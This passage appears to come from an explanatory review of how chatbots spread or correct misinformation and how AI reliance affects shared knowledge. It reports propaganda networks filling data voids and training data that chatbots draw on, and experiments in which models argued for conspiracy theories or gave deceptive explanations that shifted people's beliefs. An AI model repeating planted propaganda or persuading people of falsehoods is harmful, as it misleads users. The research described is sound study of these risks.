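Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, not grooming, explain most of the bad answers. If the network had succeeded in influencing chatbots generally, its sites should have appeared in answers to every kind of question. But of the 34 responses that linked to Pravda, 20 came from the five obscure prompts and 14 from NewsGuard's five, which were also highly specific. None came from the three prompts about well-known claims.

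Their other results also support this. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Citing a bad source was often harmless because the answer disputed it.

A data void explains when a chatbot is vulnerable, but not who put the false claim there. Alyukov and colleagues take the network's tendency to surface only where nobody else has written as evidence against grooming. But any network that publishes millions of articles on everything will tend to show that pattern. They reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources put out. That is a fair argument about the network's strategy, but it matters less to the person reading the answer, who is misled whether or not the publisher was targeting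 her question.

NewsGuard's findings are closer to the Harvard study's than the headlines suggest. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots did well on heavily covered events, such as the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, and badly on obscure ones. Several repeated a made-up story about the death of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor who the Danish military says never existed. Chatbots also did worse in languages with less reliable news. Some stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other sites.

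The evidence therefore favors data voids as the main explanation for which questions models get wrong, with planting as one way the voids fill with false text. Blocking known propaganda sites removes some sources of that text but doesn't fill the void with reliable ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and others also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, so corrections can reach answers the same way false claims do.

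These audits mostly concern what chatbots find when they search the web, where a company can respond by blocking a site. Removing a claim that a model learned in training is much harder. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda pages there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny fraction of the archive, which has about 2 billion items in a single monthly release, but these pages could be most of what it contains on an obscure topic.

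DFRLab writes that this material will "almost certainly" skew future answers, which goes beyond its evidence. Developers filter the archive before training, and the model DFRLab tested was trained on text written before most Pravda articles existed. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word when given its first sentence, but it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A model that can complete an article from its opening also won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when answering a question.

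NewsGuard's broader audits, which cover false claims in the news generally, seem to show chatbots getting worse. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If every other reply was a debunking, the share of debunkings rose too:

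100 − 18 − 31 = 51% in 2024, and 100 − 35 − 0 = 65% in 2025.

Chatbots therefore gave more wrong answers and more right ones. They also became less accurate when they answered, with false answers rising from about 26% (18 / 69) in 2024 to 35% in 2025. NewsGuard blames web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent news but exposed them to unreliable pages. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of a little over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

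### How this differs from ordinary rumor

A rumor usually passes between people who can object to it. When someone posts a false claim on social media, other users can reply, and researchers can count how many people saw it. When a chatbot makes a false claim in a private chat, there is "no post to flag", as Sadeghi puts it, and the conversation isn't seen by fact-checkers or by friends who know better.

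A popular model also reaches far more people than any one gossip. Suppose a million people ask about the same event and the model repeats a false claim in 5% of its replies. Then 50,000 people get the false version, each separately and without knowing that the other 950,000 got something else. Alyukov and colleagues found that repeated answers from three of their four chatbots differed in only 3% to 4% of cases, and Gemini's in 17%. So people who asked one of those three the same question would usually have got the same answer, right or wrong. Different chatbots also tended to fail on the same prompts, so asking another one is a weaker check than it seems.

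When a person passes on a rumor, listeners can often tell that it is gossip, even if the person has forgotten where it came from. A model can present the same rumor in the style of a reference work. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, the chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The source was a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian sites had spread. Meta AI's caveat that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

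Propagandists can then use the answer as evidence. Sadeghi reports that Chinese and Russian state media have quoted chatbots to support stories with little other evidence. A reader who distrusts Russian state television may find an American company's chatbot more convincing, even if the chatbot got the story from Russian sites.

Central control lets a company correct an error for everybody at once, which nobody can do with a rumor. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for them. But this works only if somebody finds and reports the error, and the people who already read the wrong answer won't hear about the correction.

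### Whether asking a model makes beliefs more or less accurate

Language models repeat some false claims, but they also correct false beliefs, so the repetition alone does not show that they make people more misinformed overall. Two 2024 experiments with models that are now old gave very different results, and researchers have since run more experiments.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, some with a fact-check by ChatGPT. ChatGPT recognized 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about most of the true ones and called some of them false. On average, its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly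 called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure.

A model that honestly says it is unsure about a false story can therefore mislead people, perhaps because they expect a fact-checker to condemn false stories and take anything milder as partial support. The experiment also shows why a fact-checker needs to be accurate about true headlines as well as false ones. A checker that called every headline false would catch all the false ones but still make people worse informed.

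*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports a large benefit from talking to a model. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker who examined a sample of the model's claims judged more than 99% of them true. Few people have a friend who can answer detailed claims about the September 11 attacks at any hour, so for most participants the realistic alternative was no such conversation.

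The researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, which an ordinary chatbot may not do if the user wants agreement. In early 2026, a team that included all three also tested the opposite instruction. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. Danry and colleagues (2025), whom Zhao and colleagues cite, found that deceptive explanations from models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones. A model's ability to persuade therefore does not by itself favor the truth. In the 2026 experiments, though, telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation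 undid the new beliefs.

People now also ask models to check posts in public. On the social network X, a user can tag Grok, the site's own chatbot, under a post and ask if it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.7 million such requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, from February to September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about 55% of the time and Perplexity about 58%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. In an experiment in the same study, the models' fact-checks moved people's beliefs toward the truth about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew a check came from Grok, so people's opinion of the source affected whether they accepted it.

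This result is better than the one DeVerna and colleagues got, probably in large part because the newer models could search the web and were less often unsure. Also, because Grok's replies are public, bystanders reading the thread can again object to what it wrote.

For most people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, which can also mislead them. Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited by Alyukov and colleagues, found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. NPR made the most direct comparison by putting the same 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time. They left claims entirely unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though a search engine passed if just one relevant link on its first page did not repeat the claim. A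 real user would have had to pick that link out from the others.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but those on Microsoft's Bing mostly did not. Unlike a chatbot's reply, a summary often reaches people who didn't ask for an AI answer, and most of them read no further.

NPR graded answers but did not measure what readers believed afterwards, so the net effect on false belief is still uncertain. Current evidence suggests that someone who would otherwise have checked a political claim with a search engine will probably do at least as well with a good chatbot. The risk is greatest on topics where little reliable text exists, and the user may have no way of knowing which topics those are. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher whom NPR interviewed, suggests asking the chatbot to review the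 evidence and sources and then answer again. He finds that the second answer is usually better.

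## What happens to shared knowledge when people stop seeking and producing it

Developers trained language models largely on text that people wrote for one another, such as forum answers and encyclopedia articles. If people ask a model instead of each other, they may write less of that text. The next person with the same problem also can't look up an answer given in a private chat. The effect is easiest to measure in programming, where people used to ask questions in public and chatbots became useful early.

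### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. In 2016 they posted about 110,000 questions and answers a week. By 2022 this had already fallen to about 60,000, so a further fall after ChatGPT's release that November would not by itself show that ChatGPT caused it.

To estimate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared it with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, and two were mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was still bad at advanced mathematics. They subtracted the change on these sites from the change on Stack Overflow to remove the effect of anything common to all five,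 such as a holiday. Relative to the other sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and was down about 25% by the end of that period.

The older decline can't easily explain this. Stack Overflow had been losing about 7,000 weekly posts a year, then lost about 20,000 in six months. Some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions on ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too low. A May 2023 survey of developers provides weaker evidence of the same effect. ChatGPT users were only 2.7% less likely to contribute every week than similar people who did not use it. But the survey recruited people through Stack Overflow and related sites, so it probably missed many who had left.

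The decline has since gone much further. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracked more than two million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, there were about 80% fewer questions than the trend before ChatGPT predicted. This estimate doesn't use comparison sites, so it includes the effects of anything else that drove programmers away over those three years.

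Easy questions disappeared fastest. Han and colleagues had a model sort a sample of Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The researchers conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the total has shrunk so much that, if Python is typical, programmers probably post fewer advanced questions too. For example, if the site would have had 100 questions without ChatGPT, 15 of them advanced, and now has 20, 54% of them advanced, it has about 11 advanced questions instead of 15.

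Fewer public questions do not always mean less shared knowledge. When a beginner asks a chatbot how to write a loop, for example, public answers to that question already exist. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little sign that only worthless posts had disappeared. Other users rated the remaining posts about as highly as before. First-time users posted only 8% less than expected from the comparison sites, while users with 11 to 100 earlier posts posted about a fifth less and those with more than 100 posted about 15% less.

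Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, studied who was still answering questions on the site in the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more, and their answers came to resemble what GPT-3.5 wrote in reply to the same questions. Askers accepted a smaller share of their answers than before. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, though askers accepted more of them. The site was therefore losing answers from its most useful contributors and gaining some that a chatbot had probably helped to write.

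Something similar may be happening on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. *Coding Alone?*, a study from May 2026, found that developers' output there has become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and comments. Programmers may be getting more done while publicly sharing less of what they learn.

### Wikipedia

The evidence on Wikipedia is less clear. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 write versions of popular articles, then compared the articles it could imitate closely with those it could not. If people were using ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, views and edits should have fallen more for the first group. In the year after ChatGPT's release, new articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate got about 29,000 fewer views a month relative to the others. They also got about seven fewer edits a month,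 but that difference could be due to chance.

These are relative losses. Views of the articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate hardly changed, while views of the others rose. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it would have been worst at imitating articles about later events, and those events may have attracted more interest. That could produce a gap in views even if nobody switched to ChatGPT. Lyu and colleagues adjusted for the month each article was created, which should remove part of this effect.

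Comparisons between languages are also inconclusive. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, found changes in visitor numbers for Arabic, English, Swedish and Urdu, where ChatGPT was available, but also for Russian and Uzbek, where it was not. Overall, there is some evidence that people read less of the Wikipedia content that ChatGPT could provide, but no firm evidence that they wrote less. Editors may react more slowly than readers, however, and the data from Lyu and colleagues end in November 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots.

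### Doctors who work with AI and then without it

Professionals may also lose skills that other people depend on. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Many clinics now have software that marks suspicious spots. This is image-recognition software, not a language model, but a doctor could come to rely on either in much the same way.

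In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared how often doctors found adenomas without AI software before and after they began using it routinely. The rate fell from 28.4% of colonoscopies to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Sánchez treats this as a finding to follow up, not an established effect, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of other changes. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time for each of them.

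A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
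|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while it was on. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the trial included only 13 doctors, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The margin of error for the experienced doctors extends down to a rate of about 23%, so the trial only narrowly rules out a loss as large as the one in the 2025 study. The effect on trainees may even be positive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six people.

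Even if the loss is real, patients may still gain on balance. In two randomized trials that Sánchez reviews, the software raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If it does that when it is on, and doctors' detection rate is 6 points lower than it used to be when it is off, a clinic's overall detection rate rises if it uses the software in more than 6 / (6 + 9) = 40% of colonoscopies, or more than 6 / (6 + 14) = 30% with the larger gain. These thresholds are rough because the numbers come from different studies. The loss would do the most harm when the software fails, or when a doctor has to judge whether to believe it.

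### Why other people's understanding matters

A doctor's ability to work unaided also matters to people who never meet her. Hardwig's chain of people who rely on one another has to end with someone who has examined the evidence. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) develops a similar idea into a theory of collective justification, in which a community can be justified in believing many things that no single member could justify.

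Hila thinks this takes three things. In each field, some people must understand the reasons for what the field accepts. The community must have reliable ways of passing results on to everybody else. And because both can go wrong, people must apply high standards in their own field and monitor how trustworthy their sources are in others. In Hila's example, commuters cross a bridge without knowing any engineering. The engineer who built it may have followed a safety standard that she learned as a rule, but she can look into the reasons behind the standard and argue for changing it when new evidence appears.

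According to Hila, a language model can pass on conclusions reliably but has no access to the reasons that make them well founded. Little changes if one engineer takes an answer from a model, but if most engineers always do, a standard could stay in use after nobody is left who can explain or correct it, and later models would have fewer well-reasoned texts to learn from. Even if each engineer were relying on a good source, engineers as a group would be less able to notice when it was wrong.

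Hila describes what could happen and gives no measurements. Hila acknowledges that the problem might partly correct itself, since people would have a new reason to work things out if reliable knowledge stopped growing. But that reason may be too weak if the person who does the work gets little of the benefit.

### How better advice could destroy shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem mathematically. One of its examples is a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug to get her own system running again. A clear public explanation would help many other programmers, but she would gain little from writing one. In the model, people therefore choose how much effort to put into learning based only on their own problem, and general knowledge is a by-product of that learning.

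A good decision takes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. The model measures both by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means smaller errors. A person's precision about her own case is the sum of the precisions of what she already knows, what she learns through effort, and the AI's advice (τ).

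Advice is a substitute for effort, because someone who already has a good answer gains less from working on the problem herself. General knowledge has the opposite effect. It pays to study one's symptoms closely if medicine can explain them, and there is little point if it can't. Effort therefore falls as τ rises and rises with general knowledge, which changes from one period to the next as follows:

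X(t+1) = [Σ² + (X(t) + λIe)^(−1)]^(−1)

- X(t) is the precision of the community's general knowledge in period t.
- e is the effort each person puts into learning.
- I is the size of the group that pools what its members learn.
- λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort adds.
- Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate.

People start each period with precision X(t), their effort adds λIe, and change in the world then removes some of the total. With made-up values of Σ² = 0.1, X = 5 and λIe = 5, X in the next period is 1 / (0.1 + 1/10) = 5, so effort exactly offsets change. If effort falls by half and stays there, X drops to 4.3 in the next period and eventually settles at 3.9. If people stop learning altogether, X falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2, and continues toward zero.

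Acemoglu and colleagues call that end point knowledge collapse. The example shows that collapse requires effort to keep falling as knowledge falls, and that a single drop is not enough. Whether effort keeps falling depends on how strongly people respond when learning becomes less rewarding. In the model, effort e lowers a person's payoff by e^α / α, so a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 1 / (α − 1) percent. If that reduction is greater than 4%, collapse is stable, meaning that a community whose knowledge is already close to zero will lose the rest.

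The threshold comes from comparing, for small X, the effort needed to keep X constant with the effort people choose. The effort needed is roughly proportional to X², so halving knowledge cuts it to a quarter. The effort people choose is roughly proportional to X raised to half the response. With a response of 8, halving knowledge cuts chosen effort to (1/2)⁴, or a sixteenth, which is too little to maintain even the smaller stock. With a response of 2, chosen effort falls only by half, and knowledge recovers.

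When the response is above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can stay at a high level, while one that starts with too little collapses. More accurate advice raises the starting knowledge a community needs to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy every community collapses. When the response is below 4, a community with any knowledge recovers from a setback, but more accurate advice still lowers the level at which its knowledge settles.

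This is also why better advice can leave people worse off. In the model, an estimate has a 68% chance of being close enough to the truth to be useful if its precision is 1, 95% if it is 4, and 99.7% if it is 9, so further gains in precision soon matter little. Suppose a decision succeeds only if a person's general knowledge and her knowledge of the case are both close enough. If both have a precision of 4, she succeeds 0.954 × 0.954 ≈ 91% of the time. If better advice raises precision about her case to 9, but people's lower effort eventually reduces the precision of general knowledge to 1, she succeeds only 0.683 × 0.997 ≈ 68% of the time. She is then worse off unless she values the effort she saves more than that loss. She would still be right to take the advice, because one person's refusal would not restore general knowledge.

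### Whether the assumptions hold

In the model, knowledge of a case is worthless without general knowledge. This assumption is reasonable for a doctor, who can't treat symptoms she doesn't understand, but less so for a patient. Correct advice to go to the hospital helps the woman with the headache even if she knows no medicine, because the advice already draws on medical knowledge. The AI in the model provides only knowledge of the individual case, while a real chatbot also provides general knowledge and retains much of what the textbooks said even if people stop reading them.

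This stored knowledge loses value only as the world changes. If the world doesn't change, Σ² is zero, the formula becomes X(t+1) = X(t) + λIe, and general knowledge can never fall. Human anatomy is close to this case. Programming tools, drugs and tax rules change much faster, so the danger is greater there. The decline of Stack Overflow is therefore more worrying than a similar decline on a site about ancient history would be.

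It is also unclear whether people respond strongly enough to cause a collapse. With a response of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the response for any real field. They note that professional standards weaken the response, since medical students must complete years of training however good the software gets.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own, which is no longer true. Models now prove new theorems, and a computer can check the proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension on what they call synthetic data, which adds a fixed amount s of AI-generated knowledge in each period:

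X(t+1) = [Σ² + (X(t) + λIe + s)^(−1)]^(−1)

General knowledge then can't fall to zero. In the example above, with s = 1 and no human effort, X settles at about 2.7. More accurate advice still lowers general knowledge, because it discourages people from learning.

But this result depends on s staying the same as advice gets better. The progress that makes a model a better adviser probably also makes it better at research, and if s rises fast enough along with τ, general knowledge could grow while people learn less. Acemoglu and colleagues did not model AI that makes more discoveries as its advice becomes more accurate, but in another extension they let more accurate AI pool human knowledge better. General knowledge still vanishes there as advice becomes extremely accurate, provided the pooling doesn't improve too quickly.

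AI research is likely to help mathematics sooner than medicine, because finding out whether a new headache drug is safe takes trials with patients.

### A cap on accuracy and Robbins's reply

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a regulator could prevent general knowledge from collapsing by deliberately making AI advice less accurate. If general knowledge had already fallen too low, the regulator would first block the advice completely so that people had to learn for themselves. Once knowledge had recovered, the regulator would allow advice again but cap its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run.

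This would be hard to defend as a real policy. Acemoglu and colleagues judge it by average welfare over an endless future, so what happens to people during the recovery doesn't affect the result, even though some of them would have no doctor to ask. The regulator would also have to know the best accuracy, and the room for error could be small. When the group that shares knowledge is very large, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which every community collapses. Since a stable collapse requires α to be below 1.25, the best accuracy would then be more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse.

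The model more strongly supports better sharing (a larger I). Better sharing always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, without depriving anyone of good advice. For example, a company could make it easy for programmers to publish the solutions they reach with its chatbot.

Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out people whose main work is to maintain general knowledge. The title refers to anthropological research on grandmothers, who are past having children but keep providing for younger relatives and passing on what they know. Experienced doctors, lawyers and engineers who train others play a similar role. They still have a reason to teach when AI advice improves, because they are not trying to solve a problem of their own. Their contribution would act like s in the formula above, keeping general knowledge from reaching zero. Instead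 of making AI advice worse, Robbins would create positions for senior practitioners to check and correct what language models produce.

This rules out a fall to zero, as Robbins rightly says, but not a large decline. Better advice still reduces general knowledge when s is in the formula. Experienced people may also contribute less than Robbins expects. Stack Overflow's most active users are a rough equivalent of the grandmothers, and they too posted less after ChatGPT arrived, cutting back more on answers than on questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering became less rewarding once fewer people were there to see it. But those users were volunteers, and people whose job is to teach or do research have more reason to continue.

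### When a model learns from people who learned from it

Shared beliefs can also become less accurate even when people put in as much effort as before. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which an AI system learns from people's beliefs, people move toward its output, and the system then learns from them again. All the original information is equally good, but beliefs become less accurate because some people's information counts for too much.

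In an example with invented numbers, two equally large groups estimate the same quantity. The first group's information points to 1 and the second group's to 0, so the ideal consensus is 0.5. In each round, people take a weighted average of the two groups' views. The first group gives its own view a weight of 0.8 and the second group's 0.2, while the second group gives the first group's view 0.4 and its own 0.6. These weights are the rows of a trust matrix T.

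Without AI, the two groups' beliefs are 0.8 and 0.4 after one round and 0.72 and 0.56 after two. They eventually meet at 0.667. The second group listens to the first twice as much as the first listens to the second, so the first group's information counts for two-thirds of the result.

Now add an AI system. Its first output is an average of the original beliefs, using training weights α. After that, it keeps a share ρ of its previous output in each round and takes the rest from current beliefs, so a low ρ means fast updating. Both groups give its output a weight of β = 0.3. When both groups rely on it equally, the paper's formula for the consensus is

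p = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + z₁ + z₂), where z = (1 − ρ) α [J − (1 − β)T]^(−1).

Here p(0) holds the original beliefs, 1 and 0, and J is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For equal training weights and fast updating (ρ = 0.1), the inverse matrix has rows (2.685, 0.648) and (1.296, 2.037). This gives z = (1.792, 1.208), and

p = (0.5 + 1.792 × 0.8 + 1.208 × 0.4) / (1 + 3) = 0.604.

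The other cases follow in the same way:

| Training weights | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.604 | 0.535 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.679 | 0.693 |

With equal weights, the system brings the consensus closer to 0.5 than the 0.667 that people reach alone, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it makes the consensus worse.

The consensus is a mix of the system's first output and people's average belief after their first round of talking to each other. The first output's share is β / (β + 1 − ρ), which is 25% with fast updating and 75% with slow updating. With equal weights, the first output is 0.5, which counts the original information fairly. People's beliefs after one round average 0.639, because the first group has already started to sway the second. Slow updating therefore gives 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.639 = 0.535. With unequal weights, the first output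 is 0.7, which is worse than anything people would have settled on by themselves, and slow updating preserves more of that error.

The paper's general result concerns a majority and a minority whose members listen mostly to their own side. A developer is unlikely to know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any training weights would improve on having no AI across a range of such conditions. They find that a range of weights would if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but almost none would if it updates faster.

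Fast updating can still help, as it did in the illustration when the weights were equal. The test is also strict, since the same weights have to work for every degree of reliance on AI in both groups. But it identifies a real problem for a developer who retrains often on recent text, much of which people may have written after consulting the previous model.

Training data that favor the majority are especially harmful. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and the two rely on AI equally, the AI makes beliefs less accurate whenever the majority gets more than 80% of the training weight. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately separate.

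Acemoglu and colleagues also consider several local systems, each of which learns about one topic from the group with first-hand information about it. One such system might learn about a region's health problems from the region's own clinics. Local systems improve beliefs on every topic compared with no AI, even when they update quickly, because a mistake on one topic does not spread to the others. Replacing them with a single global system makes beliefs worse on at least one topic.

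This advantage comes partly from the setup, in which every local system already learns from the right people and those people rely on it most. In practice, someone would first have to find out which group is well informed, just as a novice has to work out who the experts are. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are closer to global systems, although one that searches the web can still take its answer from a local source, such as the voter's local election office when the question is about voting.

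## Whether a language model can be an expert or an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be an expert or an epistemic authority. Part of the dispute is about definitions, but some of the arguments would change how the woman with the headache should treat a model's answer.

A common argument against models is:

1. An epistemic authority on a subject knows or understands much more about it than the people who rely on it.
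2. Knowing and understanding require beliefs.
3. Language models have no beliefs.
4. So a language model can't be an epistemic authority.

In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi takes this argument from Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), but Hauswald doesn't accept its conclusion. He points out that people relate to models much as novices relate to experts. This leaves philosophers to deny that models are authorities, grant that models have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority, as Hauswald does.

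### Authority without beliefs

In Hauswald's account, a person defers to a model when she treats its outputs as signs that certain claims are true, and the signs are strong enough for her to believe those claims. The outputs must also be reliably connected to the truth. Authority therefore depends on what a source does for the person relying on it. If a model reliably answers a woman's questions about headaches correctly, and she could not do as well herself, it can be an authority for her even if it believes nothing. Bell (2026) writes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald reached this view partly by noticing that people already defer to things that have no beliefs.

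Bell objects that the definition is too broad. Tree rings reliably show a tree's age, so by this definition they would be an authority on it, and "authority" would mean no more than "reliable source".

Hauswald could answer this by also requiring an authority to be able to answer many different questions about a subject. This would exclude trees without requiring an authority to have beliefs. Tree rings show only a few facts, and the person who counts them does the reasoning. A model can answer a question in ordinary words with a conclusion that might take a person years of study to reach. Goldman already has a similar requirement for experts, who must be able to work out answers to new questions.

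### Understanding and intellectual ability

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that even a very accurate AI system is not an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities and character of the person who has it. In their view, an expert must understand the subject and show certain intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. They therefore deny that accurate predictions alone give people a duty to rely on an AI system.

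A doctor's understanding matters to a patient because it helps with unusual cases. A doctor who understands how bleeding in the brain causes pain may realize that a minor fall is more dangerous for a patient on a blood thinner, even if that isn't on the doctor's checklist. If models lacked this kind of understanding, they should do worse than experts on cases unlike those they have seen before, which researchers can test. Models have passed one such test in mathematics by proving new theorems. If a model handled unusual medical cases as well as doctors do, a patient would have little reason to doubt its answers just because it lacked understanding in some deeper sense.

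Ferrario and colleagues do think AI can have "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from a biomedical ethics institute at the University of Zurich. They also argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a "hybrid" agent that can be both an expert and an authority. In their view, people should then trust the hybrid rather than the software alone.

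This suggests that a patient should prefer a doctor who uses a model to the model alone. The evidence is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists they studied did worse with AI help than the AI did alone. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that those radiologists had failed to make the AI part of their thinking, but a patient can't easily tell whether her own doctor has succeeded.

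The idea of a hybrid fits the results for laypeople better. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people using the models did far worse than the models alone, so even if the models were experts, the people did not form expert hybrids with them.

### Whether model output is "bullshit"

One of Mizrahi's own arguments relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, summarizes as a statement made without concern for the truth. A liar has to care about the truth enough to hide it. A student bluffing through an essay may not care whether a sentence is true as long as it sounds informed. Applied to models, the argument is:

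1. A statement made without concern for the truth is bullshit.
2. A model produces likely text and has no concern for the truth.
3. So its output is bullshit, even when it is true.
4. A source of bullshit does not deserve the respect that people owe an epistemic authority.
5. So a model is not an epistemic authority.

The claim that models produce bullshit is best known from Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), an account Wyatt calls influential in *Output first*. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that the claim holds whether or not a model has intentions. A model without intentions doesn't intend to convey truths, and if a model does have intentions, it intends to produce text like a person's, which is not the same as being accurate. Unlike a rock, which is also indifferent to the truth, a model produces sentences that look like claims.

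*AI and Bullshit* argues that AI output is not strictly bullshit, although it has similar weaknesses for similar reasons. Even if the output is bullshit, it doesn't follow that people should never rely on it. Hauswald makes this point in the title of a reply to Mizrahi, "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, early 2026).

Suppose a model gives the right answer to 95% of yes-or-no questions of some kind, whether the right answer is yes or no. A user who starts out 50% confident that the answer is yes, and then reads "yes", should have a confidence of

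(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 95%.

If the answers came from coin flips, the 0.95 and 0.05 in the calculation would both become 0.5, and her confidence would stay at 50%. The calculation depends on how often the source is right, so the source's attitude to the truth matters only if it changes how often that happens.

Landes argues that people can sometimes infer the truth from a lie but not from bullshit. If a friend always understates how much he sleeps and claims to have slept three hours, he must have slept more than three. If he picks a low number for effect, people can't infer how long he slept, because the number has no connection to his sleep. But the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time are connected to the truth, even if the model is indifferent to it.

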